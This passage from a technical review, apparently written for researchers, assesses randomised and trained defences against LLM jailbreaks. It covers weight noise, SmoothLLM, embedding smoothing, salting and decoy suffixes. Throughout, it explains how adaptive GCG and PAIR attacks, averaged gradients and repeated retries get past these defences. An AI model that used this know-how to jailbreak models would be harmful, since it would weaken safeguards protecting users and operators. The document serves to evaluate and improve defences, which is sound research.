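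This was a replay test, since the attacks altered the pictures to fool the original network. Potdevin and colleagues ran the altered pictures through 128 noisy copies of the network, and some still worked and seemed largely immune to the noise. These pictures had wide margins by chance. An attacker who planned for the noise would look for them deliberately.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already described how to do so. Many defences, they found, worked by making the gradients misleading or hard to use, which stops an attack from finding inputs that fool the network but doesn't remove those inputs. Against a randomised network, the attacker can run the picture through it $k$ times, with a new draw each time, and follow the summed gradient

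$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f_j(x),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's loss under the $j$th draw. Draws that happen to point the wrong way tend to cancel. This is the image version of GCG with an averaged loss.

Some later defences reportedly survived this attack. In *Defensive Tensorization*, Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021) rewrote each layer's weights as the product of smaller arrays, randomly dropped parts of one array whenever the network ran, and rebuilt the weights from what remained. Unlike Peng and colleagues' proposal, this method requires training the network with the randomness in place. Bulat and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything except the random draws.

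Their results include a replay test and live attacks on the same kind of network. The table shows how often the network gave the right label when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Without an attack, it was right 93.0% of the time.

| Attack | Made on the network without randomness | Made on the randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 85.4% | 69.9% |
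| Repeated steps (BIM) | 80.4% | 33.1% |
| Repeated steps from a random start (PGD) | 74.1% | 28.1% |

Bulat and colleagues call the attacker in the middle column omniscient because that attacker has the full weights before any random dropping. In their figures, this was much the weaker attack. Under PGD, the network labelled about three-quarters of the pictures correctly in the replay test, but little more than a quarter in a live attack. The original network, without the defence, got none right under PGD, so the randomness did help, though far less than an operator who saw only the replay results would expect.

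Bulat and colleagues then ran the summed-gradient attack with up to 20 draws per step. Their best network still labelled 54.9% of the pictures correctly, which they called a reasonable degree of robustness. The networks that relied on randomness alone scored at most 42.9% under ordinary PGD, so the best network was probably one that had also trained on attacked images. They report 75.4% under ordinary PGD for a network of that kind. If it was the same network, summing the gradients lowered its accuracy by another 20 points, and some of the remaining accuracy came from the extra training. They also concede that their networks were noticeably less robust to AutoAttack, a newer collection of attacks.

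We can't derive a figure for language models from these image results. But attackers have more freedom with text, because a suffix can be any string of tokens, while an altered image has to stay close to the original. This leaves more room to find a suffix that succeeds by a wide margin. Misleading gradients should also hamper GCG less, because it checks the true loss of the candidates it tries. On the other hand, changing tokens one at a time is a cruder way to search than adjusting pixels, and GCG often fails on well-defended models even without noise.

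### Higher cost or hidden weakness?

The best argument for weight noise against this attacker is that it makes the search take longer. At the success rate Chao and colleagues reported, GCG had to search on about 50 requests for each success against Llama-2, or roughly 100 hours on one processor. Using ten noisy copies of the model at every step would raise that to about 1,000 hours, even if the noise didn't lower the success rate. Many people who paste jailbreaks from the internet would never attempt a search that long.

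Fixed noise could make it harder to break every copy of a model if each operator or device had its own secret draw, though an attacker might still break one copy. Potdevin and colleagues compare this with a standard protection in computer security that arranges a program's memory differently on each machine, so that one exploit doesn't work everywhere.

The weakness in this argument is that the attacker may only have to find a suffix once. Zou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found suffixes that worked on many requests, and anyone can copy a suffix once it is published. If attackers learn to find suffixes that work despite the noise, the operator can't simply increase the noise without moving the model out of the safety basin.

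Bulat and colleagues write that their defence works because the loss changes at every pass, so an attack struggles to settle on a solution and meets many false minima. This explanation supports the sceptics, because a changing loss would make a suitable input harder to find but wouldn't show that none exists. For the protection to last, the noise would have to lower the success rate of even the best available suffix. So far, researchers have measured its effect only on suffixes that nobody designed to survive it.

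## Does it hold against PAIR and attackers who simply try again?

A PAIR attacker doesn't have to plan for weight noise the way a GCG attacker does, because PAIR works from the replies of whatever model it is attacking. Resending the same prompt takes even less preparation. There appears to be no published test of live PAIR, or of repeated attempts, on a model with random noise in its weights. The available evidence is limited to arithmetic and experiments with other kinds of randomness.

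### Running PAIR on the noisy model

When PAIR runs against a perturbed model, the attacker model receives that model's refusals and rewrites the prompt in response. If the noise makes one framing fail, the next draft can use another. The attack therefore adapts to the noise even if the person running it doesn't know about weight perturbation. In *Gradient Cuff* (2024), a paper on a different defence, the adaptive version of PAIR needed only the protected model's replies, while adaptive GCG needed the model's weights and the details of the defence.

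A replay test leaves out this adaptation. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR live on Gemini and got harmful answers to 73% of requests. Only 44% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4, and 25% of those that had worked on Vicuna, also worked when replayed on Gemini. On GPT-3.5, live PAIR did no better than replayed prompts. But the replayed prompts covered only requests where PAIR had already succeeded on another model, and those are probably the easier ones.

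In Belkhiter and colleagues' tests on quantised Vicuna, a live PAIR run also succeeded more often than replayed prompts. If the same is true of weight noise, a replay test will make the defence look better than it is.

Testing this directly would take little compute. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' experiments, so attacking all 100 JailbreakBench requests would take at most 9,000 replies for each type of noise. The choice of judge would matter, though. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran PAIR with 27 queries per request on Llama-2-7B without a system prompt and measured a success rate of 99%, compared with Chao and colleagues' 4%. They used different requests and a judge that scores compliance, and they cautioned that PAIR often weakens a request until the answer is no longer very harmful.

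### Fixed noise and fresh noise

If the noise is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary model whose weights differ from the public ones. Under deterministic sampling, the same prompt always gets the same reply, so PAIR's feedback is as reliable as it would be without the defence, and a prompt that works will keep working until the operator changes the noise. Keeping the noise secret doesn't hamper PAIR, because it never uses the weights.

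Fresh noise makes the feedback to PAIR less reliable. Suppose a prompt works on 60% of noise draws. PAIR sends it only once, so 40% of the time it gets a refusal and rewrites a prompt that was already good. PAIR may also stop at a prompt that works on only 10% of draws, because it happened to get a favourable draw. If the attacker publishes that prompt, nine in ten people who try it once will get a refusal.

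However, an attacker who wants one harmful answer needs a prompt to work only once, and the defence draws new noise for each query, so every retry has a new chance of success. Unreliable feedback interferes with PAIR's refinement, but most of PAIR's successes come in the first or second round, after little or no refinement.

Write $q$ for the share of noise draws on which a particular prompt gets a harmful answer. If the attacker sends that prompt $N$ times and the operator uses deterministic sampling, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

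$$P_{\text{fixed}} = q, \qquad P_{\text{fresh}} = 1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

Fixed and fresh noise give an attacker the same chance of success on a single try. With more tries, fresh noise is worse for the operator unless $q$ is 0 or 1. The formula for fixed noise covers only one unchanged prompt, but an attacker can still improve their chances by sending different ones. If the service picks words at random, resending the same prompt also helps, even with fixed noise.

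### How quickly retries add up

If each independent draw gives the attacker a 10% chance of success, the chance that 22 tries all fail is $0.9^{22}$, or 9.8%, so the attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per try | After 5 tries | After 22 tries | After 90 tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 59.5% | 230 |
| 5% | 22.6% | 67.6% | 99.0% | 45 |
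| 10% | 41.0% | 90.2% | 99.99% | 22 |

The same arithmetic applies to plain harmful requests. Even at a noise scale well inside the safety basin, an occasional noise draw might make the model answer one. If one draw in a thousand did, someone who sent the request 693 times would have an even chance of getting an answer. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the operator would need to test about 3,000 draws without a failure.

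The table's figures apply when tries are independent and all have the same chance of success. This is true of one prompt sent to separate noise draws under deterministic sampling, but not of an average over many requests, because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose one request in ten works on every draw and the other nine never work. The average is again 10% per try, but 22 tries succeed on only 10% of requests, the same as one try.

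Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model them by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). With parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected share of requests on which all $N$ tries fail is

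$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 3.6$, the average is still 10% per try, but most requests have a lower chance than that. After 22 tries, the attacker succeeds on 56% of requests instead of 90%. Reaching 90% takes about 1,040 tries.

Feng and colleagues made 100 tries per request and used this model to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a method that used each request's observed rate directly. In the model, the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks as a power of $N$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses similar power laws for repeated sampling in general. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak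 success follows a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the number of tries tested are risky. Nobody has measured how $q$ varies between prompts under weight noise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Breadth* how much this variation can matter. They disguised 100 harmful requests, then sent each disguised prompt 100 times unchanged. One defence they tested, SAGE, has the model assess the request and answer it in a single reply, so random sampling can change the verdict between tries. Another, a separate classifier, always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.

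On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 tries, the attacker had broken 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. If every request were equally likely to break on every try, the attacker would have broken about 18 against SAGE and 99 against the classifier. The classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests, so retrying gained the attacker little on the rest.

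When Zhang and colleagues switched the models to deterministic sampling, the number of requests jailbroken despite SAGE fell from 12 to 0 on Gemma and from 59 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. Without a defence, the numbers fell much less, from 97 to 74 and from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic safety check. Their experiments didn't alter any weights, but weight noise redrawn for each query would also make the model's decision to refuse vary between queries, which fixed noise wouldn't.

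### Voting over several noise draws

An operator could try to make fresh noise more dependable by generating five replies, each with its own draw, and refusing unless at least three of them comply. If each draw independently has a chance $p$ of complying, the chance that the vote goes the attacker's way is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

Voting cuts a jailbreak's chance of success from 20% per draw to 5.8%, but raises a 60% chance to 68.3%. It helps the defender only when the jailbreak works on fewer than half of draws, and it makes any jailbreak designed to work on most draws more reliable.

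Voting also doesn't stop retries. If each try has a 20% chance of success without voting, the attacker needs 11 tries for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and voting raises that to 39. The attacker then sends about three and a half times as many queries, while the operator generates five times as many replies for every user, including those with harmless requests. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this extra computation as the major drawback of defences that vote over altered copies of a prompt. Weight noise would add to it because the weights must also be changed.

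The fall from 20% to 5.8% also depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. If a quarter of an attacker's prompts work on 80% of draws and the rest never work, the average is still 20% per draw. Voting then raises the overall success rate to 24%, because the prompts that can work now do so 94% of the time. If all five draws always gave the same result, voting would not change the success rate.

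Zhang and colleagues' results show that a persistent attacker can often get past SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the prompt five times and takes a vote. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate per try from about 50% to 33%, but the share of requests broken within 100 tries fell by only two and four percentage points. It did better on Gemma, where that share fell from 97% to 54%. These results probably overstate the defence's effectiveness, because its internal judge received the undisguised request, which a real operator wouldn't have.

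An operator could instead keep the same five secret copies of the model and have all of them vote on every query. If sampling is deterministic, resending a prompt would produce the same result. PAIR could still adapt to the five copies as it would to any fixed model.

### Random variation as an attack

Researchers have also used randomness to attack models. In 2024, Vega and colleagues tested 17 models by making small random changes to the text of 450 harmful requests, with 25 tries at each request. Under deterministic sampling, the most effective kind of change raised success rates by 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the rate rose from 23.6% to 40.0%.

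The benefit mostly disappeared when the models' output was sampled randomly. Sampling 25 replies to the unchanged request reached 38.7% on Llama 3 8B. Adding random changes to the prompt then raised or lowered the average by about three points, depending on how many of the 25 replies the judge had to flag. If weight noise works similarly, fresh noise would help a persistent attacker most on a service with deterministic sampling, because on other services the attacker already gets a different reply each time.

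Vega and colleagues also repeated the attack on models with weights rounded to four bits. Like fixed noise, rounding changes the weights once and leaves them the same for every try. It made Llama 3 about 10 points easier to break but had little effect on Llama 2. Qwen 2 7B seemed safer, but this may be because its replies got worse in general. An operator can't assume that a fixed change to the weights will help against repeated attempts, even if it stops some stored prompts.

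Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the embeddings of plain harmful requests and drew new noise for each try. They tested six open models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and every model eventually gave a harmful answer to every request. The average number of tries ranged from 1.4 to 9, depending on the model. No request took more than 16 tries except on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the maximum was 160.

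With noise, it took 1.8 tries on average to get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Retrying alone can't explain this, because without noise the model answered only 8% of the requests even when given 20 tries. The noise itself must have greatly weakened its refusals.

The success rates in this experiment don't carry over to weight perturbation. The noise was in the embeddings instead of the weights, and the attacker ran the model and chose the noise scale that produced the most harmful answers. An operator using weight perturbation would choose a scale at which the model still refuses plain requests. But Dubey and colleagues show that a model can lose most of its refusals while still writing usable text, as Llama-2 did in one of Peng and colleagues' examples. An operator who set fresh noise too high could let ordinary users get harmful answers by asking a few times, without any jailbreak.

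Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 22 harmless replies 68% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. A stricter judge put the rate at 50%, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. Dubey and colleagues manually checked every reply that their judge had marked unsafe, but they counted partial answers as successes.

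### Limits on repeated queries

Fresh noise could still be useful if the operator limits how often an attacker can try. To keep the total chance of success at or below $t$, the operator can allow at most

$$N = \frac{\log(1-t)}{\log(1-q)}$$

tries, rounded down. For $t$ = 10%, that is ten tries if each has a 1% chance of success, two if each has a 5% chance, and one if each has a 10% chance.

Such a limit is more practical against some attacks than others. In three settings that Feng and colleagues tested, the attacker needed between 223 and 484 tries per request to break 95% of the requests, so a limit of 100 would have kept the attacker below that rate. PAIR averaged only ten queries per success against Vicuna, so a limit low enough to stop it would also affect people who rephrase an innocent question a few times. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that PAIR's prompts withstand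 random character changes better than GCG suffixes do, so they may also be harder to disrupt.

The operator also has to recognise repeated attempts. Identical prompts are easy to count, but PAIR writes a new one each time and sends it in a separate conversation. Counting refusals per account would catch some of these attempts, though an attacker can open more accounts. If a prompt is published, no single person has to retry it. If it works on 10% of draws and 22 people each send it once, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer. None of these limits apply when people run an open model on their own computers, where they can leave out the noise.

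The operator can also limit the number of noise draws instead of the number of queries. If the operator keeps five noisy copies of the model and uses deterministic sampling, an unchanged prompt has at most five independent chances to succeed. With $q$ = 10%, the probability of success can't exceed 41%, however often the attacker resends the prompt. Assigning each account permanently to one copy would lower that limit to 10% per account, and the attacker would have to rewrite the prompt or open another account to get a new chance.

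## How does random weight noise compare with other ways of disturbing a jailbreak?

Random weight noise changes the model rather than the jailbreak prompt. Other defences add noise to the prompt or its embeddings, or retrain the model so that old jailbreaks stop working. Researchers have tested these defences on far more GCG prompts than the handful Peng and colleagues replayed on Llama-2, and have tested some of them on PAIR prompts too. None of these studies includes random weight noise, so any comparison is indirect.

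### Random changes to the text

The SmoothLLM defence copies the user's prompt several times, changes a random share of the characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A judge then checks whether each reply is a jailbreak. If more than half are, the user gets one of those, and otherwise the user gets one of the others.

*SmoothLLM* reports results for ten copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed in each copy. On Vicuna-13B, GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench requests fell from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's fell only from 82% to 47%. PAIR's rate fell from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

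GCG suffixes may be less brittle than the paper's best-known claim suggests. According to its text, attack success falls below 1% when 10% of a suffix's characters are changed by inserting characters or replacing a continuous patch. The figure caption instead attributes the drop to swapping scattered characters. But in a test on Vicuna with two copies per prompt, changing 10% of the characters left success rates of 19.1% with insertions, 13.9% with swaps and 39.8% with patches. With two copies, the attacker gets a harmful reply only if both produce one, so a single altered copy must have succeeded at least that often. According to the appendix, the brittleness figure came from running the whole defence with two to ten copies, so voting probably accounts for part of the drop. An operator who added weight noise without a vote would get only the effect of a single disturbance.

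SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to between 66% and 69%. To fix this, the paper proposes answering the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. It reports that this restores performance on ordinary instructions and keeps GCG's success rate on Vicuna at 0%. That 0% is inconsistent with the rule as written. Most altered copies of a GCG prompt fail to produce a jailbreak, so the model would answer the original prompt and give the attacker the harmful reply.

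The paper includes an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through random character changes, so the attacker optimised suffixes against a substitute defence that applies similar noise to tokens. Against SmoothLLM, these suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is only modest evidence of robustness, because the attack relied on suffixes transferring from the substitute to the real defence.

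### Random noise in the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a defence that adds noise inside the model, to the embeddings of the user's prompt. RESTA makes ten noisy versions of the prompt, has the model predict the next token of the reply from each, and uses the most common prediction. After 20 tokens, the model continues the reply using the prompt without noise. RESTA and GCG both rely on the fact that the opening of a reply usually determines whether the rest is harmful.

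One study replayed JailbreakBench's stored prompts on Vicuna-13B. At the highest noise level it lists, GCG's success rate fell from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84.1% to 30.4%. This is a cleaner comparison of the two attacks than most, because the model, noise and judge were the same for both.

Noise at that level made the model's replies substantially worse. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another model compares its replies with reference replies, fell from 61.5% to 50.3%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow precise instructions, fell from 47% to 27.5%. At less than half that noise level, the IFEval score was 44.4%, but PAIR still succeeded half the time. An operator who wants to stop PAIR therefore has to accept a much less useful model than an operator who is only worried about GCG.

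Hase and colleagues also tried random character changes with RESTA's token-by-token vote. GCG succeeded 44% of the time and PAIR 63.4%. The defence's effectiveness therefore depends on what the noise disturbs, even when the voting method stays the same.

When RESTA added more noise to a few input vectors, GCG's success rate fell faster than the model's usefulness. Weight noise would need to do the same to be a workable defence. RESTA's noise levels can't be converted to values of $\alpha$, though, because $\alpha$ describes changes to billions of weights instead of a few input vectors.

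Results for both defences suggest that random noise stops GCG prompts more reliably than PAIR prompts. The difference may be smaller for weight noise, because a GCG suffix depends on an exact string of tokens, which weight noise leaves intact. Character changes and embedding noise damage that string directly. Belkhiter and colleagues' replay test on quantised models also left the prompts intact, and the difference there was smaller according to the human raters' figures.

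### Searching for noise that restores a refusal

A single random draw may miss the noise that would make a model refuse, so *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (May 2026) describes a detector that searches for it. The detector disturbs the embedding of a token in the prompt and checks whether the model now refuses. It first moves the embedding towards a few "anchor" tokens that often produced refusals in earlier trials, then tries random amounts of noise. If the model refuses within a set number of tries, the detector blocks the prompt as a jailbreak.

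On Vicuna-13B, this reduced GCG's success rate from 80% to 1% and PAIR's from 69% to 0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG fell from 19% to 0% and PAIR from 31% to 4%. The gap between the attacks nearly disappeared, which suggests that PAIR prompts are also sensitive to noise, but only to some of it. As the noise increased, refusals and unaffected replies alternated, instead of refusals taking over at some threshold.

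An operator could apply this rule to weight noise by running each prompt on several noisy copies of the model and refusing if any copy refuses. With ten independent copies, a jailbreak that has a 60% chance of working on each copy would get through 0.6% of the time, but one that has a 95% chance would get through 60% of the time. The rule would also increase refusals of harmless prompts. If each copy wrongly refused 1% of them, ten independent copies would together refuse 9.6%. Nobody appears to have measured how often weight noise causes such refusals.

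The detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 2% of ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval. Those prompts are mostly far from any forbidden subject, so JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which cover the same topics as its harmful ones, would be a harder test. The search also takes longest on harmless prompts, because it stops early only if it finds a refusal. The detection rate reached about 90% within 50 tries, so an operator who wanted that rate would have to run up to 50 checks on nearly every harmless prompt.

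In the paper's tests on Vicuna, PAIR ran live against each defence. It succeeded on 69% of requests without a defence and only slightly fewer, 63%, against SmoothLLM. Its success rate was 36% against RESTA and 2% against the detector. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also writes prompts in ordinary language, still succeeded 33% of the time against the detector, so resistance to PAIR doesn't imply resistance to every attack of that kind. The paper reports no adaptive GCG attack, which would search for a suffix that keeps working when noise disturbs the embeddings. Such an attack would closely resemble averaging GCG's loss over draws of weight noise.

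### Changing the weights by training

Training can also change the weights so that a jailbreak stops working. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes LLM salting, which researchers at the security company Sophos presented in 2025 at a conference on machine learning in information security. The name comes from password salting, which adds a different random value to each password so that attackers can't reuse a precomputed list. Attackers can reuse jailbreaks in a similar way because many companies run the same open models.

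Salting fine-tunes the model to keep giving good answers and refusing harmful requests, but with activations on harmful requests that no longer line up with the original refusal direction. In effect, the model learns a different internal way to refuse. The training targets this alignment at five middle layers, where it had been strongest during refusals.

Vörös then replayed 300 GCG prompts per model, all of which had worked on the original model. Their success rate fell to 2.75% on Llama-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B, and scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change noticeably. The experiment didn't include PAIR or new GCG runs on the salted models. The results therefore support salting as protection against reused prompts, but don't show how well it would work against an attacker who has the salted weights.

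In the control conditions on Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning and changes to the system prompt each left roughly 40% to 60% of the GCG prompts working. If changing the system prompt, which doesn't alter the weights, can stop about half of 300 GCG prompts, Peng and colleagues' result on six prompts is little evidence that weight noise has any special effect.

A trained change can do more than a random one because training chooses its direction. In the margin argument, a change $\delta$ to the weights alters a prompt's compliance score by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. Suppose that the change has overall size $c$ and the model has $n$ weights. Ignoring differences between layers, the typical effects are

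$$|g \cdot \delta_{\text{random}}| \approx \frac{c\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad g \cdot \delta_{\text{best}} = -c\,\|g\|.$$

For a model with $n$ weights, a change in the best direction is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as random noise of the same size, or about 84,000 times for seven billion weights, and it always lowers the score. Training won't find the best direction for any single prompt, because the change has to work for many prompts and preserve the model's other abilities. But even a poorly aimed change can be far smaller than random noise with the same effect. Random noise needs no training data and takes little compute to redraw, whereas each new salted model requires another round of fine-tuning.

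### Decoys for the attacker's search

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mislead the search for a suffix. They chose a set of rare "trap" tokens and fine-tuned the model so that suffixes containing them look promising to an attacker minimising a loss like GCG's, but are less likely to produce the harmful answer. An attacker should then either settle on a useless suffix or find a working one that contains trap tokens, which the operator can recognise.

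GCG and four other suffix attacks directly targeted trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. This was a harder test than the salting one, which replayed old prompts. GCG's reported success rate fell from 28% to 0% on Qwen, from 7% to 0% on Llama and from 71% to 5% on Vicuna.

The abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%, and the individual entries confirm this. The abstract therefore understates the rate by a factor of at least 100.

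Even the 1% figure excludes most of the harmful answers, because Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as stopped if its suffix contains a trap token. Across five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced harmful answers, and 109 of those counted as defended because their suffixes were traceable. The defence still greatly reduced GCG's success, from 106 harmful answers on the undefended models to nine in 300 attempts. An attack designed to produce transferable suffixes succeeded much more often, with 91 harmful answers in 300 attempts, all traceable.

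An operator could block prompts that contain trap tokens before the model answers them. Du and colleagues set the threshold for tracing at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which is zero, so a single trap token is enough to exceed it. Up to a fifth of harmless prompts could therefore also contain a trap token.

The main adaptive test used GCG on Qwen with 25 requests. The attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them, and no attack succeeded. With only 25 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. Letting the attacker search for longer didn't help either. Neither test used a method like Yang and colleagues' Checkpoint-GCG, which carries a suffix from the undefended model to the defended one in stages. That method seems well suited to a defence meant to mislead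 the search, because the attacker starts with a suffix that already works on the undefended model.

It is also unclear whether the decoys caused the result. The training combines four special objectives with an ordinary one, and when Du and colleagues removed any one or two of the four, GCG still failed on all 25 requests. They report no control trained with the ordinary objective alone. The harmful requests for training and testing both came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100, so the models may have learned to handle those specific requests. The defence does not cover PAIR.

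### What a formal guarantee requires

The results so far concern particular attacks. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a model will keep refusing whatever method the attacker uses. Their noise hides random tokens in the user's prompt. They first fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens so that it can recognise a harmful request from fragments. The model then judges many partly hidden versions of the user's prompt, and the majority verdict determines whether it refuses.

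Suppose that the user's text has $N$ tokens, of which the model sees a random $k$, and that the attacker replaces $r$ of them. The chance that all $r$ replacements are hidden is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Whenever that happens, the model receives exactly the same input as it would have without the attack, so its verdict is the same. In the worst case, the attacker controls the verdict on every other version. The share of versions judged harmful, $p_{\text{refuse}}$, can then fall by at most $1-\rho$, and the share judged harmless, $p_{\text{comply}}$, can rise by at most the same amount. The refusal is safe if

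$$p_{\text{refuse}} - p_{\text{comply}} > 2(1-\rho).$$

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the system prompt or chat formatting, and that the model recognises the original request by a wide enough margin. The fine-tuning helps widen that margin, but the proof depends on hiding tokens.

The paper's derivation arrives at the condition above, but its theorem and algorithm mistakenly use $1-2\rho$ on the right-hand side, which is easier to satisfy. If the model sees 70 tokens of a 100-token prompt, the proportion that Cheng and colleagues recommend, and the attacker replaces one token, $\rho$ is 0.3. The derived condition then requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because the margin can't exceed 1. The published condition requires only 0.4. A model that complied whenever it saw the attacker's token would comply on 70% of the versions, and the vote would favour compliance,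 so the published guarantee is wrong in this case.

The derived condition gives no guarantee unless the model receives fewer than half of the tokens. If it receives 10 of 100, the guarantee covers at most six replaced tokens. At that proportion, Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28 and an MMLU score of only 34.2%. A typical GCG suffix is longer than six tokens (those in *SmoothLLM* averaged about 95 characters), and PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt.

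Adding weight noise to an ordinary model gives no similar guarantee. The proof requires the noise to sometimes remove every trace of the attack, but a model with noisy weights always receives the entire jailbreak prompt. No draw of the noise is guaranteed to turn the prompts with and without the suffix into the same input. In the formula, $\rho$ is therefore zero and the required margin is 2, so the proof doesn't establish any protection.

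Guarantees of this kind cover small changes to whatever the noise is added to. Gaussian noise on an image can protect a classifier against small changes to the image. By the same reasoning, noise on the weights could protect a model's behaviour against small changes to the weights, such as tampering. A jailbreak changes the prompt, so a guarantee based on weight noise would not cover it.

SmoothLLM has a different kind of guarantee, which assumes that a suffix always fails once at least $m$ of its characters have changed. The result depends almost entirely on $m$. With the average prompt and suffix lengths for Llama-2 and 5% of characters changed, a single altered copy defeats the suffix about 99% of the time if $m$ is 2, but only about 1% of the time if $m$ is 8. An adaptive attacker would look for suffixes with a large $m$. One could write a similar guarantee for weight noise by assuming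 that jailbreaks fail on most draws, but an operator needs to find out whether that assumption is true.

### Comparing the measurements

The table gives each defence's results on Vicuna-13B where they exist. If there are none, it gives results on the models the defence's developers used. Arrows point from the undefended model's result to the defended model's result.

| Source | What changes | Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness | Adaptive attack |
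|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | All weights, at random | Llama-2-7B | 66.7% → plotted only, pooled with PAIR | Pooled with GCG | Not measured with the jailbreaks | None |
| *SmoothLLM* | Characters, at random | Vicuna-13B | 58% → 1% | 82% → 47% | PIQA: 77.4% → 66–69% | GCG through a substitute, no stronger |
| Hase and colleagues | Embeddings, at random | Vicuna-13B | 94% → 2% | 84.1% → 30.4% | AlpacaEval: 61.5% → 50.3% | None |
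| *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* | Embeddings, by search | Vicuna-13B | 80% → 1% | 69% → 0% | AlpacaEval: 61.5% → 61.2% | PAIR, 2% |
| Vörös | Weights, by training | Llama-2-7B | 100% → 2.75% | – | MMLU: no clear change | None |
| Du and colleagues | Weights, by training | Vicuna-13B | 71% → 5%, not counting traced jailbreaks | – | MMLU: 54.6% → 50.4% | GCG on Qwen, 0 of 25 |
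| Cheng and colleagues | Visible tokens, at random, after training | Llama-3-8B | 84.2% → 1.2% | – | "Benign accuracy": 96.5% → 94.1% | Not specified |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and judges. GCG's success rate on undefended Vicuna-13B ranges from 58% to 94%. The gap is wider for Llama-3-8B, where Cheng and colleagues report 84.2% and Du and colleagues 7%, although both say they used JailbreakBench's requests. Cheng's team used Llama Guard 3 backed up by a phrase search and Du's team used a GPT-4o judge, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

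Some rates also have different denominators. Hase and colleagues' 84.1% for PAIR is 69 of 82 stored prompts, the same number of successes as the detector paper's 69% of 100 requests. For Vicuna, RESTA's GCG and PAIR success rates and usefulness scores in the detector paper's replay table almost exactly match those published by Hase and colleagues, so they were probably copied. The table's 30% for PAIR against RESTA would be about 25% with the denominator used for the detector paper's own results.

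The usefulness scores need the same caution. Cheng and colleagues say they measured benign accuracy on MMLU, but report 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting.

SmoothLLM has had the most outside testing. Hase and colleagues found that it cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 7%, and Du and colleagues found a fall from 71% to 2%, so its effect on ordinary GCG prompts looks solid. Its effect on PAIR looks weaker than first reported. In Hase and colleagues' replay, it cut PAIR's success rate only from 84.1% to 65.8%. They also measured an AlpacaEval score of only 27.8%, but they changed characters at twice the rate used in SmoothLLM's own PAIR test. Both teams were introducing competing defences and had little reason to find SmoothLLM's best settings. The detector paper tested RESTA in settings that Hase and colleagues had not, including live attacks and Qwen2.5-7B.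 On Qwen, RESTA cut GCG's success rate from 19% to 8% and PAIR's from 31% to 22%. The results for the detector, salting, TrapSuffix and certified masking all come from their developers.
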